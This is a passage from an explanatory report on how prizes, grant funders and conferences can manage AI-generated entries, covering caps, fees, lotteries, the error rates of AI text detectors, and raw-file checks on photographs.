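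Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv has limited how much science people can share based on how much spare time its moderators have. In her view, a researcher who uses AI and automated experiments to get real results faster now has to wait to share them, for no scientific reason. Her complaint is reasonable, and arXiv partly concedes it. Boboris calls the cap a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its tools and works out how many papers an author can now be expected to write.

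In a literary prize, people can more easily evade a cap by entering under false names. Chakrabarty and colleagues mention an author who reportedly published more than 200 romance novels in a year under 21 pen names. A limit of five entries per name would have allowed her 105 entries. Organisers can check for repeated addresses and payment details, and verify finalists' identities before announcing them, but a determined person can get round most of these checks.

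Caps can also encourage people to credit collaborators who contributed nothing. ICLR limits a team to one paper if none of its members has the experience to review for the conference, since such teams add to the reviewing load without sharing it. In explaining the policy, ICLR acknowledges that experienced researchers could now offer to put their names on papers they had no part in, and that the rule will hold back some good newcomers. Teams without a qualified reviewer submitted about 20% of the previous year's papers. Reviewers accepted these at roughly half the usual rate, but some were excellent.

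NIH's cap has a less obvious drawback for junior researchers. A senior scientist who has used all six of her applications for the year can't co-lead a younger colleague's application until the next year, even if the project needs her.

### Asking for more effort

STOC allows each person to appear on no more than five submissions, and its other rules make each paper more work for its authors. Authors must put their names on their papers, post them publicly before the deadline, and record a talk of 20 to 30 minutes explaining the work. They may use AI but must disclose any substantial use. The committee was worried about authors who could generate a result without understanding it.

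The video has an advantage over most limits because the work falls on authors, and reviewers don't have to watch it. An author can record one talk in an afternoon but needs a week of evenings to record five. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, a paper counts as withdrawn if no video arrives, and reviewers may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. The second rule could hurt people who are nervous on camera or speak English as a second language, although STOC lets authors ask for exceptions.

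These measures did not keep the number of papers down to the usual level. The committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600 papers, and perhaps many more without new rules. STOC's public list has 1,665. The rules may have prevented a larger increase, but STOC has no comparison group to show whether they did.

STOC's requirement that authors submit every paper to arXiv by 2 November also conflicted with arXiv's cap on submissions. A theorist working alone who had three new papers ready in October could post only two of them that month. People with co-authors could divide the submissions among themselves.

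Prizes should be careful about copying the requirement in these rules that entries be public and named. Naming entrants would remove the anonymity that seems to help new writers, and many magazines won't buy a story that has already appeared online. A short recorded introduction, which the office keeps from the judges until after scoring, would require some of the same effort from entrants without causing either problem.

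### Fees and deposits

AI has removed some of the effort that used to limit the number of entries, and an entry fee can partly replace that limit. A £5 fee would also pay for twenty minutes of a reader's time per entry at £15 an hour, however many people enter.

However, a fee may deter honest entrants more than AI users. In the earlier example of a £2,500 prize, an honest entry was worth £2.50 on average and an undetected AI user's entry £7.50. A £5 fee would deter an honest entrant who cared only about money, but the AI user would still pay it.

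Fees work much better against bulk entries. Someone who generates 100 careless stories, each with a 0.01% chance of winning, can expect to win £25 in total. Even a £1 fee per entry would cost them £100.

Entry fees hurt poorer entrants most, especially in international contests, where £5 may be trivial in one country but enough for a day's food in another. Some people also have no card that works abroad. The Commonwealth prize, which is free to enter, would probably lose some of its early-career finalists if it charged a fee. Organisers can offer waivers, but writers may feel embarrassed to ask, particularly if they have to prove they are poor.

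A better arrangement for most prizes is to make the first entry free and charge for any others. Most honest writers would pay nothing. The organiser would still have to catch people who claimed several free entries under different names.

An organiser could also take a refundable deposit. If the deposit were £10 and the organiser wrongly kept it from 2% of honest entrants, honest entrants would lose 20p each on average, while a bulk sender who forfeited 90% of their deposits would lose £9 per entry. But entrants would still need £10 to begin with, and the organiser would make money by rejecting people, which looks bad even if the readers are scrupulous. The organiser should keep a deposit only for reasons anybody can check, such as a duplicate entry or a chatbot's reply left in the text, and not because a reader suspects that AI wrote the story.

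### Short first-stage proposals

Funders can save a lot of time by asking for an outline first. If two readers spend 15 minutes each on 2,000 outlines, that takes 1,000 hours. If the best 500 applicants then submit full proposals, with four reviewers for each as before, reviewing them takes another 6,000 hours. The total is 7,000 hours instead of 24,000, and the 1,500 rejected applicants don't have to write a full proposal.

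The saving depends on readers making good choices from very little text. AI is good at writing a convincing page, and an outline gives it fewer technical details to get wrong. *The Verification Bottleneck* cites evidence that AI-assisted manuscripts with more sophisticated writing are less likely to be published later, whereas the opposite is true of human-written ones. First-stage readers who reward elegant prose could therefore choose the wrong people. Outlines also take less time to write, so more people may send them.

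Unusual projects are at particular risk of being rejected at a one-page first stage. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, compare a proposal to study AI news systems in a language with few speakers with one about a popular English-language system. The second looks more feasible because it already has data and early results. If feasibility always decides which project is funded, the lack of earlier research on the smaller language will keep it poorly studied. A full proposal has room to explain why the preparatory work is worth paying for, but a single page may not. Funders could reserve some second-stage places for promising ideas that aren't ready yet.

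Some funders have tried using AI for initial screening. The Spanish funder La Caixa has people quickly check the proposals its software would reject. A UKRI-funded cybersecurity call went further and let AI remove half the applications before anyone read them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). After a backlash, CRANE, which ran the call, agreed to reassess all the rejected applications, so much of the time saved was probably lost (Times Higher Education, *Grant proposals rejected by 'AI triage' to be reassessed*, 2026).

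### Partial lotteries

In a partial lottery, reviewers fund the best applications, reject those below a set standard and draw lots among the rest. The funder with 2,000 applications might award 100 grants outright and draw the other 100 from 400 good proposals, giving each a 25% chance.

The main argument for a lottery is that reviewers agree so little. If two reviewers' scores correlate at 0.2, the difference between the 200th and 201st proposals is already mostly luck, and a panel that spends a day debating it is wasting its time. A lottery also can't favour famous names or fashionable topics among the proposals in the draw.

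Evidence from trials is encouraging but limited. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used a lottery for one type of grant, for unconventional ideas, since 2013. Liu and colleagues (2020) surveyed its applicants and found that 63% of respondents supported the lottery and 25% opposed it. Support was weaker for lotteries in other kinds of grant. The British Academy began drawing lots for its small research grants in 2022 and has reported awards to a more diverse group of researchers. Neither scheme was designed to deal with AI-generated applications.

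A lottery could attract more AI-generated proposals, because a proposal only has to be good enough to enter the draw rather than among the best. If 400 acceptable proposals compete for 100 grants, each has a 25% chance. If AI brings another 400 up to the standard, that chance falls to 12.5%. An applicant with ten acceptable proposals would also get ten entries, so funders should allow each person only one place in the draw. Funders still have to read every application to decide which are good enough, so a lottery reduces the time spent debating applications more than the time spent reading them.

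A draw hurts applicants whose work is slightly better than the others in it and who would have won if a panel could see the difference. That loss is small in a grant round where panels can rarely see it. It is harder to accept in a literary prize, because the winner is supposed to be the judges' favourite, but a prize could still use a draw at an earlier stage. If first readers had to fill a longlist of 200 and were sure of only 150 stories, they could draw the last 50 at random from the borderline ones and leave the panel to choose the winner as usual.

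## Screening written entries with detection software

Caps and fees can keep the number of entries manageable, but they don't show which entries AI wrote. The best commercial detectors now very rarely mistake writing done entirely without AI for AI writing. They are much worse at showing how an entrant used AI, which many contest rules depend on.

### How a trained detector works

Developers of a trained detector collect a large amount of human writing and have AI models write counterparts to it. Pangram and GPTZero were both trained on pairs like these, according to *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026). The texts in each pair need to be similar in subject and length. If all the human samples were short stories and all the AI samples were essays, software that merely recognised essays would get a perfect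 score.

The developers then train a classifier, a program that scores a passage between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the program until the human samples score low and the AI samples score high. Developers can also find human passages that still score high and retrain the program on them. Pangram credits this step with pushing its false positive rate towards zero, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that has tested three commercial detectors.

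A detector usually divides a long entry into passages, called windows, and scores each one. It flags a window if

s ≥ τ

where s is the score and τ is the threshold. Raising the threshold protects more human writers but lets more AI text through. If two of a story's ten windows pass the threshold, its AI share is 20%. An organiser who acts on any flagged window would question the author, while one who uses the 25% cut-off that Chakrabarty and colleagues chose for "substantial" AI text in novels would not.

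Finally, the software labels the whole document. GPTZero estimates how likely the text is to be "human", "mixed" or "AI written", picks the most likely label and adds a confidence level. Its "AI written" label also covers human text that AI has rewritten. Pangram's "mixed" label means some windows look human and others look AI-generated. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, warn that this label doesn't show what AI did in an article.

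Some detectors rely on perplexity, a measure of how improbable each word is according to a language model. AI text tends to use more predictable words than human text. This method doesn't need training pairs, but it can mistake plain or formulaic human writing for AI text because that writing is predictable too.

Nobody can check an AI detector's result the way an organiser can check a plagiarism report against the copied source, because the detector has no source to show, as *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out. The passages a detector highlights are not much better as evidence. In trials that *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) describes, the detector Pangram changed its labels for some sentences when only the text around them had changed.

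### Looking at the story instead of the style

Most detectors respond mainly to wording and sentence structure. In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) tried to detect AI fiction from storytelling choices. They took 10,272 published short stories, had an AI model write a prompt to fit each one, and gave the prompts to five other models. Together with the originals, this made 61,608 stories, averaging nearly 5,000 words.

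One of the five models, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, then answered 304 questions about every story, such as how openly it states its theme and how often it jumps in time. A classifier using only the answers to the 257 questions unrelated to style distinguished human from AI stories with a score of 93.2% on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives both groups equal weight. The AI stories tended to explain their themes and follow one tidy plot, while the human stories had more flashbacks and more morally ambiguous choices.

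A classifier that used the text itself scored 99.9% on the same stories, so plot is the weaker clue. However, plot may stay useful for longer, because rewording a story doesn't change its plot. The narrative classifier still scored 93.9% on stories whose style had changed.

An accuracy of 93% is far too low to justify accusing anyone. A person who writes a fable with a clear moral and a simple timeline makes several choices that the classifier links to AI. The human stories also came from published anthologies, and beginners may plot their stories differently. It is more useful to ask writers about their narrative choices, since they can usually explain why a story starts in the middle.

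### Independent tests

The broadest comparison of commercial detectors is Jabarian and Imas's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025). They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, in six genres ranging from novels to restaurant reviews, and had four AI models write a counterpart to each. Pangram flagged none of the 1,000 human-written novel excerpts as AI, while Originality.ai flagged 0.25% and GPTZero 0.45%. A free detector based on the RoBERTa model and trained on the output of a much older AI model flagged 53%. An organiser considering a free detection website should find out which detector it runs.

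These results slightly overstate the detectors' accuracy, because Jabarian and Imas set each detector's threshold to the one that worked best on the test passages. They also found more errors on short texts. Among restaurant reviews under 50 words, Pangram wrongly flagged 2.5% and GPTZero 3.3%. Detectors are therefore a poor choice for short poems or one-line answers on an entry form.

Epoch AI tested the detector versions available in June 2026 at their default settings. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human passages by 99 established authors. Originality.ai flagged 19, of which 16 were fiction. Even for a detector that flagged none of the 495, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, which would mean 36 entries wrongly flagged in a contest with 6,000 human-written entries.

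Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested Pangram and GPTZero on summaries of academic papers. Neither detector flagged any of the 306 summaries collected from 2013 to 2015. Saha and colleagues tested both detectors on peer reviews from 2017 or earlier. Pangram made no errors, and GPTZero had a 1% error rate.

The admissions essays that Isley and colleagues studied are closer to contest entries than the texts in the other tests. The essays were private, while the other tests used public texts. Saha and colleagues point out that the companies may have included some of those public texts in their training data. The table counts only texts that a detector labelled as AI, and GPTZero's figure for the essays includes only those it labelled with high confidence.

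| Test | Human writing | Pangram errors | GPTZero errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | Novel excerpts | 0% | 0.45% |
| Epoch AI | Blogs, fiction and science | 0% | 0% |
| Karr and colleagues | Academic summaries | 0% | 0% |
| Saha and colleagues | Peer reviews | 0% | 1% |
| Isley and colleagues | Admissions essays | 0–0.1% | 0.1–0.3% |

GPTZero's error rate was 0.5–1.4% per applicant, higher than its rate per essay, because each applicant sent several essays and any of them could be misclassified. "Mixed" labels were much less reliable. When Isley and colleagues also counted "mixed" labels at any confidence level, GPTZero flagged 5–7% of pre-ChatGPT applicants and Pangram flagged 6–12%. An organiser who treats "mixed" as a sign of cheating could suspect one honest applicant in ten.

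Cleaning the files before scanning them also prevents mistakes. Isley and colleagues removed headers, formatting marks and the essay questions before their final scan. This changed the labels of 1,015 essays (2.7%), 865 of which had been labeled AI.

Detectors catch nearly all AI text written from a simple prompt. Epoch AI found that the three detectors it tested missed at most two of 297 such passages. When the models imitated a particular author, the detectors missed 10–18%, mostly in scientific writing; in fiction they missed only 1–5%. But Pangram missed 97% of passages from the fine-tuned models that were so popular with trained readers, so results on ordinary chatbot prose are a poor guide to how well detectors would catch a determined entrant. Rewriting tools can also defeat detectors, so a "human" label doesn't prove that a person wrote the entry.

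### Whether software can separate editing from generation

Many contests allow AI to correct or polish an entrant's own writing but not to write the entry. To test whether detectors can enforce such a rule, Karr and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash improve the prose of the human-written summaries and also write new summaries directly from the papers.

| Text | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
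|---|---|---|
| Summaries from 2013–2015, improved by AI | 64% | 38% |
| Summaries from 2023–2025, improved by AI | 80% | 49% |
| New summaries written by AI, both periods | 97% | About 85% |

An organiser who saw a Pangram flag on one of these texts would have little idea whether AI had improved a person's summary or written the whole thing. GPTZero distinguished these cases somewhat better but missed more of the new summaries.

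Saha and colleagues got much lower figures when they asked AI models to polish human peer reviews for grammar, flow and clarity while keeping the structure and content. On the harder part of their test, Pangram labelled 3.1% of the polished reviews "AI" and GPTZero labelled 3.4%. The instructions probably explain much of the difference. Karr and colleagues asked for prose that sounded more human and didn't limit the model to small corrections, so their "light" edits may have been quite heavy.

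If 2,000 entrants polished their work with AI, as the rules allowed, even a 3% error rate would give about 60 of them the same label as someone who had generated the whole entry. The detectors' other labels also differed. Pangram labelled 75% of the polished reviews "human", while GPTZero labelled only 10.5% "human" and most of the others "mixed".

Detectors also can't identify who supplied the ideas. Saha and colleagues took the main points from human reviews and had AI expand them to about four times the length. Pangram labelled 93% of the results "AI", although a person had made the judgments in them. That label is reasonable for the wording, and the organisers of a literary prize might well accept it, but it would be less useful to a grant-maker who cares mostly about the research plan.

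Entrants may not know how much the AI changed their work. Saha and colleagues found that models sometimes added new points to a review when asked only to polish it, particularly if the instructions didn't tell them to preserve the content. A writer could therefore honestly declare that AI had only polished her essay, without realizing that it had also added ideas.

The model rule for a short story prize allows correction but not rephrasing, a boundary that suits detectors better. In further tests by Saha and colleagues, edits like those made by the grammar checker Grammarly were the only kind of AI help that didn't lead detectors to label a worrying number of texts as "AI". AI translation did, so a prize that lets entrants translate their stories with AI should not rely on a detector at all.

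### What the error rates mean for a large prize

How many people a detector wrongly flags depends on its false positive rate and on how many honest people enter. A hypothetical example is a detector that screens the 7,806 stories entered for the 2026 Commonwealth prize and misses 10% of the AI-generated ones, about the share that Pangram and GPTZero missed when Epoch AI had models imitate an author.

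If 20% of the entries are AI-generated, there are 1,561 AI stories and 6,245 human ones. The detector catches 1,405 of the AI stories. It also flags about 6 human writers if its false positive rate is 0.1%, or about 125 if the rate is 2%.

If only 1% of the entries are AI-generated, the detector catches 70 of those 78. At a 2% false positive rate, it also wrongly flags 155 of the 7,728 human-written entries, so about 69% of its flags are wrong.

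| AI-generated entries | False positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1% | 1,405 | 6 | 0.4% |
| 20% | 2% | 1,405 | 125 | 8% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 70 | 8 | 10% |
| 1% | 2% | 70 | 155 | 69% |

The general formula is

W = f(1 − b) ÷ [f(1 − b) + (1 − m)b]

where W is the share of flags that are wrong, b is the base rate, f is the false positive rate and m is the false negative rate.

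A detector score of 0.98 doesn't mean there is a 98% chance that AI wrote the story. That chance also depends on b, the share of entries written by AI, which the organiser doesn't know and the detector doesn't have when it calculates the score. The same score makes AI authorship more likely in a contest full of AI entries than in one with hardly any.

Detection companies' own figures can understate how often their software flags human writing as AI. Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* gives a false positive rate of 0.004% for its detector on academic essays and quotes a rate of 0.51% from its rival Turnitin. Among 6,245 human writers, those rates would produce about 0.25 and 32 false positives, respectively. Neither figure comes from short stories, and a test needs tens of thousands of texts to measure a rate as low as 0.004%.

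### Which honest writers get flagged

An average error rate can hide a much higher rate for some writers. If a classifier's samples of human writing include a lot of American journalism and very little Nigerian fiction, it may have too few examples to distinguish a Nigerian writer's formal phrasing from similar phrasing by AI. If 500 of the 6,245 human writers used a dialect with a false positive rate of 2%, and the rate for everyone else were 0.1%, the detector would wrongly flag 10 of the 500 and about 6 of the other 5,745. The group would make up 8% of the writers but receive more than 60% of the false positives.

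Concern that detectors wrongly flag people writing in a second language dates mainly from 2023, when Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on English essays by Chinese students. One detector flagged nearly 98% of the essays as AI-written, according to *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), while the detectors rarely flagged essays by native speakers. The likely reason is that second-language writers often choose common words and simple sentences. Detectors tend to treat such predictable text, which has low perplexity, as AI-written. Turnitin replied that its detector showed a significant gap between native and non-native writers only on texts under 300 words.

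Those results come from detectors that are now several years old. Isley and colleagues studied essays by applicants to a selective American master's programme and found no sign that GPTZero made more mistakes on those by international applicants, or by applicants who had taken an English language test. This is encouraging for essay contests, although these applicants probably write better English than many second-language writers.

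Other recent results are much worse. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 freely available detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native English speakers. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, false positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. They also tested versions of the same manuscripts that professional editors had corrected by hand. The editing lowered MAGE's false positive rate from 16.7% to 7.6% but raised Fast-DetectGPT's from 25.2% to 31.6%. Since the author and the content stayed the same, the detectors must have been responding to style.

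Park and colleagues didn't test Pangram or GPTZero, and they had no manuscripts by native speakers for comparison. So their study shows that some detectors perform very badly on non-native writers' work, but not that all do, or that academics who are native speakers would have fared better.

Errors can also depend on the type of document. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) used a free, open version of Pangram, set to flag 1% of human text in a standard test collection. Among web pages from before 2022, it flagged 4.5% of English pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. The errors clustered on particular websites, perhaps because of their page templates. Pangram's commercial version flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from the same period, so a contest that gets many bilingual entries has good reason to pay for it.

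The evidence on subject matter is harder to interpret. Pangram flagged 27% of the recent theology summaries that Karr and colleagues collected, but only 2% of the chemistry summaries. Texts with more long words and academic vocabulary got higher scores. But Pangram flagged no summaries from 2013–2015 in either subject, so theologians may use AI more than chemists do. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* acknowledges that the evidence on autistic writers is only anecdotal.

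Some writers may also be at higher risk of being wrongly flagged every time they enter. The admissions data allow a rough check. Pangram labelled 2.8% of the 2022 essays "AI" or "mixed". If those mistakes had been spread randomly across the essays, about 13% of applicants with five essays would have had at least one. In fact 12% did, so the mistakes were only slightly concentrated on particular people.

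### Why asking a chatbot is not a test

Asking a chatbot whether AI wrote an entry is an unreliable substitute for using a detector. A chatbot normally has no record of what it wrote for other users, and nobody has established an error rate for its answers. Its reply will sound plausible, but the reasons it gives would often sound just as convincing in support of the opposite verdict.

Karr and colleagues tried this with GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model. It flagged 46.7% of the summaries from 2013–2015, on which Pangram and GPTZero had made no mistakes. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 2,900 of the 6,245 human writers in the earlier example.

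*Operation-Guided Progressive Human-to-AI Text Transformation Benchmark for Multi-Granularity AI-Text Detection* (2026) reports similar trouble with Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model. The model correctly classified 96% of human reports and 91% of human essays as human-written, but only 53% of human academic summaries. Larger models may do better, but an organiser would still have to measure their errors on the kind of writing entered in the contest before using them. Using a purpose-built detector is less work.

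### Scanning everyone or only finalists

The software itself is cheap. Jabarian and Imas put the average price at about 2 cents a passage for Pangram and 6 cents for GPTZero. Even if a full story were ten times the price of a passage, scanning all 7,806 entries with Pangram would cost less than $1,800.

Following up the results takes far more work. With 20% AI entries and a 2% false positive rate, the software would flag 1,530 stories. Contacting each writer and reading their drafts, at two hours per story, would take more than 3,000 hours. An organiser who couldn't do that much work would have to reject people based on the software's result alone or ignore most of the flags.

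Scanning a shortlist of 25 is much more practical. If 20 of the stories were human-written, a 2% false positive rate would produce at least one wrong flag in about one contest in three, and the organiser would have time to investigate it properly. Scanning a longlist of 200 is a reasonable compromise for a prize with more staff, since it leaves time to replace an entry before the panel chooses its winners.

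The drawback is that AI entries still take up the first readers' time and may push human stories off the longlist. A contest with that problem could scan every entry and have readers start with the unflagged ones. This is fair only if they also read the flagged ones.

Scanning everyone can also show how common AI entries are without singling out anybody. The raw share of flagged entries, p, needs correcting for the detector's mistakes:

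b = (p − f) ÷ (1 − m − f)

If a detector flags 1,530 of 7,806 entries, the flagged share, p, is 19.6%. With a false positive rate of 2% and a false negative rate of 10%, the formula gives a base rate of AI entries of 20%. An organiser could publish that figure, or use it to decide whether next year's contest needs an interview round.

### Consent and confidentiality

Most commercial detectors require the organiser to send the text to another company. The writer of an unpublished story may reasonably want to know whether that company will keep it or use it to train software. Karr and colleagues tell universities to follow privacy law before uploading students' confidential work, and contests that handle personal essays have similar duties in many countries.

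An organiser should settle these questions with the company before the contest opens, and put the answers beside the consent box on the entry form. Something like this would do:

> We may check longlisted stories with [name of detector]. We will send the text without your name. The company will delete it within [number] days and will not use it for training. If you do not agree, you can still enter, and we will ask to see your drafts instead.

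Asking for drafts instead stops people from avoiding all checks by refusing the scan.

A prize with very sensitive entries could run an open detector on the organiser's own computer, which avoids sending the text anywhere. However, the open version of Pangram made many more mistakes than the commercial one in tests by Visokay and colleagues. Judges should also agree not to upload entries themselves. A judge who pastes a story into a free website has shared it without permission, and may find it hard to disregard the result.

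### Thresholds and second detectors

Jabarian and Imas suggest that organisations decide how many false accusations they can tolerate, and then set the detector's threshold to stay below that limit, which they call a policy cap. In their tests, Pangram was the only detector that could meet a cap of 0.5% and still catch nearly all the AI text.

With a stricter threshold, the share of AI text that goes undetected rises much more for some detectors than for others. When Jabarian and Imas raised the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, Originality.ai's false positive rate fell from 0.27% to 0.11%, but the share of Claude Opus 4 passages it missed rose from 30% to 42%. Pangram's false positive rate fell from 0.1% to zero, and the share it missed rose only from 1.2% to 2.9%.

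The organiser of a long-running prize can measure the software's false positive rate on the kind of writing the prize receives. The organiser can scan entries from before ChatGPT, if they still exist and the writers agree, and count every flag as a mistake. Isley and colleagues did this with old applications. If the software flagged none of 1,000 old stories, that would suggest a false positive rate below about 0.3%. The organiser should repeat the test whenever the company updates the software.

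For long entries, the share of flagged windows matters too. NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, rejected 178 papers from one part of its 2026 programme, 18.4% of the submissions there, because Pangram had flagged much of their text. The organisers also checked authors' declarations and looked for suspicious patterns of submission. A rule based on the share of flagged text protects entrants from isolated errors. If a story has nine windows, each with an independent 3% chance of error, there is a 24% chance of at least one wrong flag, but only about a 3 in a million chance of five or more. Saha and colleagues caution that one author's style might cause errors throughout a text, in which case the second figure would be far too low.

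Requiring two detectors to agree can reduce the number of human writers wrongly flagged. If each detector wrongly flags 2% of human writers, and their errors are unrelated, both will flag only 0.04% of them. Among 6,245 human writers, that means two or three people instead of 125. But requiring both flags also catches fewer AI stories. If each detector independently misses 10% of them, the organiser will miss 19%.

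The benefit of using two detectors depends on choosing ones that work differently. Visokay and colleagues tested the open version of Pangram and Binoculars, which uses perplexity, on 1.77 million human-written web pages. Both detectors flagged 5,278 of the same pages, close to the 5,422 expected by chance. The open and commercial versions of Pangram were much less independent. On one set of AI texts, the commercial version missed 36% of the texts the open version missed, but only 4% of those the open version caught. Paying for two products from the same company therefore adds little.

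### What to do with a flag

A flag should lead only to questions until the organiser has other evidence. The organiser can start with checks that don't involve the writer. It should make sure that the file contains only the story, rerun the scan and read the writer's declaration. A story with a fictional chatbot, for example, may include AI text that the rules allow and the writer has declared.

If an entry is still flagged, the organiser can ask the writer for drafts and notes. It is better to ask every finalist for them, whether or not the software flagged their entry. An honest writer whose story was wrongly flagged then gets the same request as the other finalists, and the organiser may notice AI entries that the detector missed.

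Judges shouldn't see the detector's result while they are scoring. A label such as "98% AI" would be hard to ignore, even for a judge who knew the reasons to distrust it. If the drafts don't settle whether the writer used AI, the organiser can talk to her about the story, but shouldn't ask her to explain the detector's score, because an honest writer has no way of knowing why a detector flagged her writing.

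## Checking camera files, signed metadata and watermarks

Photographers can often prove more about a picture than writers can about a story, because a camera records information that the finished image leaves out. Several contests in 2025 and 2026 had to take back awards, and in most of these cases asking for the original file would probably have exposed the problem earlier.

### What a photographer can supply

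The raw file is the most useful item. In most digital cameras, each point on the sensor sits behind a red, green or blue filter and records only that colour. A 24-megapixel sensor therefore records 24 million values, and software calculates the other 48 million that a full-colour picture needs. A raw file holds only the recorded values. An image generator produces a finished picture, so a forger would have to work backwards from it to a plausible pattern of single colours, add realistic sensor noise and save the result in the camera maker's format.

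Neighbouring frames are the pictures taken just before and after the entry. Someone photographing a bird in flight may take dozens, and the wings, the clouds and the camera's position have to change consistently from one to the next.

People who enter videos can supply the original recording, including the parts they cut. Editing programs can also save a list of adjustments, which an organiser can apply to the raw file to check whether the result matches the entry. Digital painters have no camera file, but they can send a working file with separate layers.

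None of these checks is conclusive. An entrant could photograph a good print of an AI image, and the camera would produce a genuine raw file. Checking the frames shot just before and after makes this trick harder, because nothing in a print moves and its perspective doesn't change when the camera moves.

### How World Press Photo checks its finalists

World Press Photo runs an annual contest for photojournalism and documentary photography. The 2026 contest received 57,376 photographs from 3,747 photographers, according to World Press Photo's *2026 Contest winners announced* (2026). The organisers ask for original files only from people whose work reaches the later rounds. World Press Photo's *Verification process*, its page *How is manipulation detected?* and its *2026 Contest Judging Procedures* describe the steps:

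1. Staff check all entries for basic problems, such as wrong dates, stitched panoramas and multiple exposures.
2. Photographers still in the contest send the file as the camera recorded it. One raw file per picture is enough. Those who shot in JPEG, the ordinary compressed format, must send at least seven frames: the entry, three from before it and three from after. The organisers eliminate anyone who doesn't supply the files.
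3. Two independent analysts load the entry and the original into Adobe Photoshop, line them up and switch between them. Photoshop can also display only the differences. The analysts examine the pictures at full size and check whether darkening or lightening has hidden anything.
4. The analysts report to the jury before the final round. The organisers exclude any entry in which the photographer added, removed or moved something. If the photographer only changed the colours or tones a lot, the jury decides.
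5. After the jury has chosen the winners, researchers check the captions, including the place, the date and the people named.

The fourth round of judging leaves about 150 entries, eight or nine in each of three categories in each of six regions. Some entries contain many pictures, but checking them is still far less work than checking 57,376 pictures.

The comparison in step 3 suits a rule based on what the entrant did to the picture. World Press Photo's *What counts as manipulation* bans generated images, generative fill and AI enlarging tools such as Topaz Photo AI, which add detail the camera did not record. It allows AI noise reduction "up to a certain extent", so entrants can't know exactly how much is allowed. An analyst can still see whether the tool added or erased anything.

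The procedure gives photographers little chance to correct a mistake. The analysts may email technical questions, and the photographer has 24 hours to answer them, but an excluded photographer learns of the decision only after the organisers have announced the winners.

The organisers of the 2020 World Press Photo contest requested files for 341 entries, according to its *Technical Report 2020 Photo Contest* (2020). They then excluded 27 photographers for changing the content of a picture, six for excessive changes to colour or tone, six for breaking the single-frame rule and three for not sending all their files in time. If the report counted nobody twice, that is 42 people, or about one for every eight entries checked.

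Image generators were not yet a serious problem in 2020. Most photographers who erased something removed very small details, which a juror could easily miss without the original. Comparing entries with their originals should catch fully generated images more easily, since they have no original to match.

The proportion disqualified had been higher a few years earlier. TIME's *World Press Photo Finds Fewer Manipulated Entries in This Year's Photojournalism Contest* reports that the organisers disqualified 20% of final-round entries one year and 16% of 174 the next. World Press Photo says that 99% of the photographers it asked for original files in 2016 supplied them. Professional photojournalists can evidently meet this requirement, though hobbyists may be less careful about keeping files.

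### A raw file that passed the first check

Wildlife Photographer of the Year, run by London's Natural History Museum, similarly asks finalists for a raw file, an untouched JPEG with the pictures taken before and after it, or the original slide or negative, according to the museum's *Enter the competition*. It accepts DNG files, a raw format that conversion software can also write, only if the camera itself produces them. An independent consultant tests the originals. The jury's chair says in Discover Wildlife's *How to win Wildlife Photographer of the Year* (2025) that AI will "never" affect the 100 winning images.

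That is too confident, judging by what happened at Bird Photographer of the Year, a separate contest. In 2025 Baiju Patil won a Silver Award there for *Through the Marigolds*, which appears to show swallows flying over a field of flowers in India. The organisers compared all the winning pictures with the submitted raw files before announcing the results, and Patil's file seemed genuine. New information later prompted a longer technical review, and they disqualified the picture about two months after the announcement. They said they could not verify it "as a genuine raw capture" and that Patil had not provided a valid raw file when they asked again.

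Will Nicholls, the contest's director, explains in PetaPixel's *Bird Photographer of the Year Won’t Elaborate on Why It Disqualified Winner* (2025) that someone can edit an image and export it with a raw file extension, and that the resulting file may pass a standard check. The contest has not said what was wrong with the picture, so outsiders cannot tell whether Patil used AI, combined several photographs or did something else.

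The rules of Bird Photographer of the Year let the organisers ask for neighbouring frames if they need them. Patil's caption described the picture as one of "many thousands" he had taken, so he should have had plenty to send. Asking every winner for the raw file and a few neighbouring frames would add little work and make a forged file much less useful.

### The winning microscope video

Nikon Small World in Motion is an annual contest for videos taken through a microscope. On 16 September 2026 its organiser, Nikon Instruments, announced that Ning Xu, an optical engineer at Tsinghua University in Beijing, had won first prize. According to the caption, his video showed cilia in the airway of a child with primary ciliary dyskinesia (PCD). Cilia are tiny hair-like structures that clear mucus from the lungs, and in people with PCD they don't beat properly. The news spread widely, including in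 a CNN report, *Astonishing footage of abnormal cell movement in lungs wins 2026 Nikon video* (Finlay and Reck, 2026).

Robert Hirst, who has diagnosed PCD for 20 years, says he was the first to state publicly that AI had generated the video. Other scientists soon pointed out specific errors. *Open letter to Nikon Small World in Motion* (Mill, Manion, Dixon and colleagues, 2026) explains that airway cilia are about 6–7 micrometres long and the nuclei of the cells beneath them about 8–10. In the video, the cilia looked ten times as long as the nuclei, so they were at least 11 times too long relative to the nuclei. The cells were also the wrong shape. One researcher quoted by TechSpot said some structures "pop in and out of existence".

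TechSpot reports that Ian Donovan, a PhD student, said the source image appeared to contain a distinctive watermark from an AI tool. Monitor's *Prva nagrada odvzeta zaradi goljufanja z umetno inteligenco* (2026), a Slovenian report, also mentions traces of AI watermarks in the source files. Neither report names the tool, and Nikon's public statement doesn't mention a watermark.

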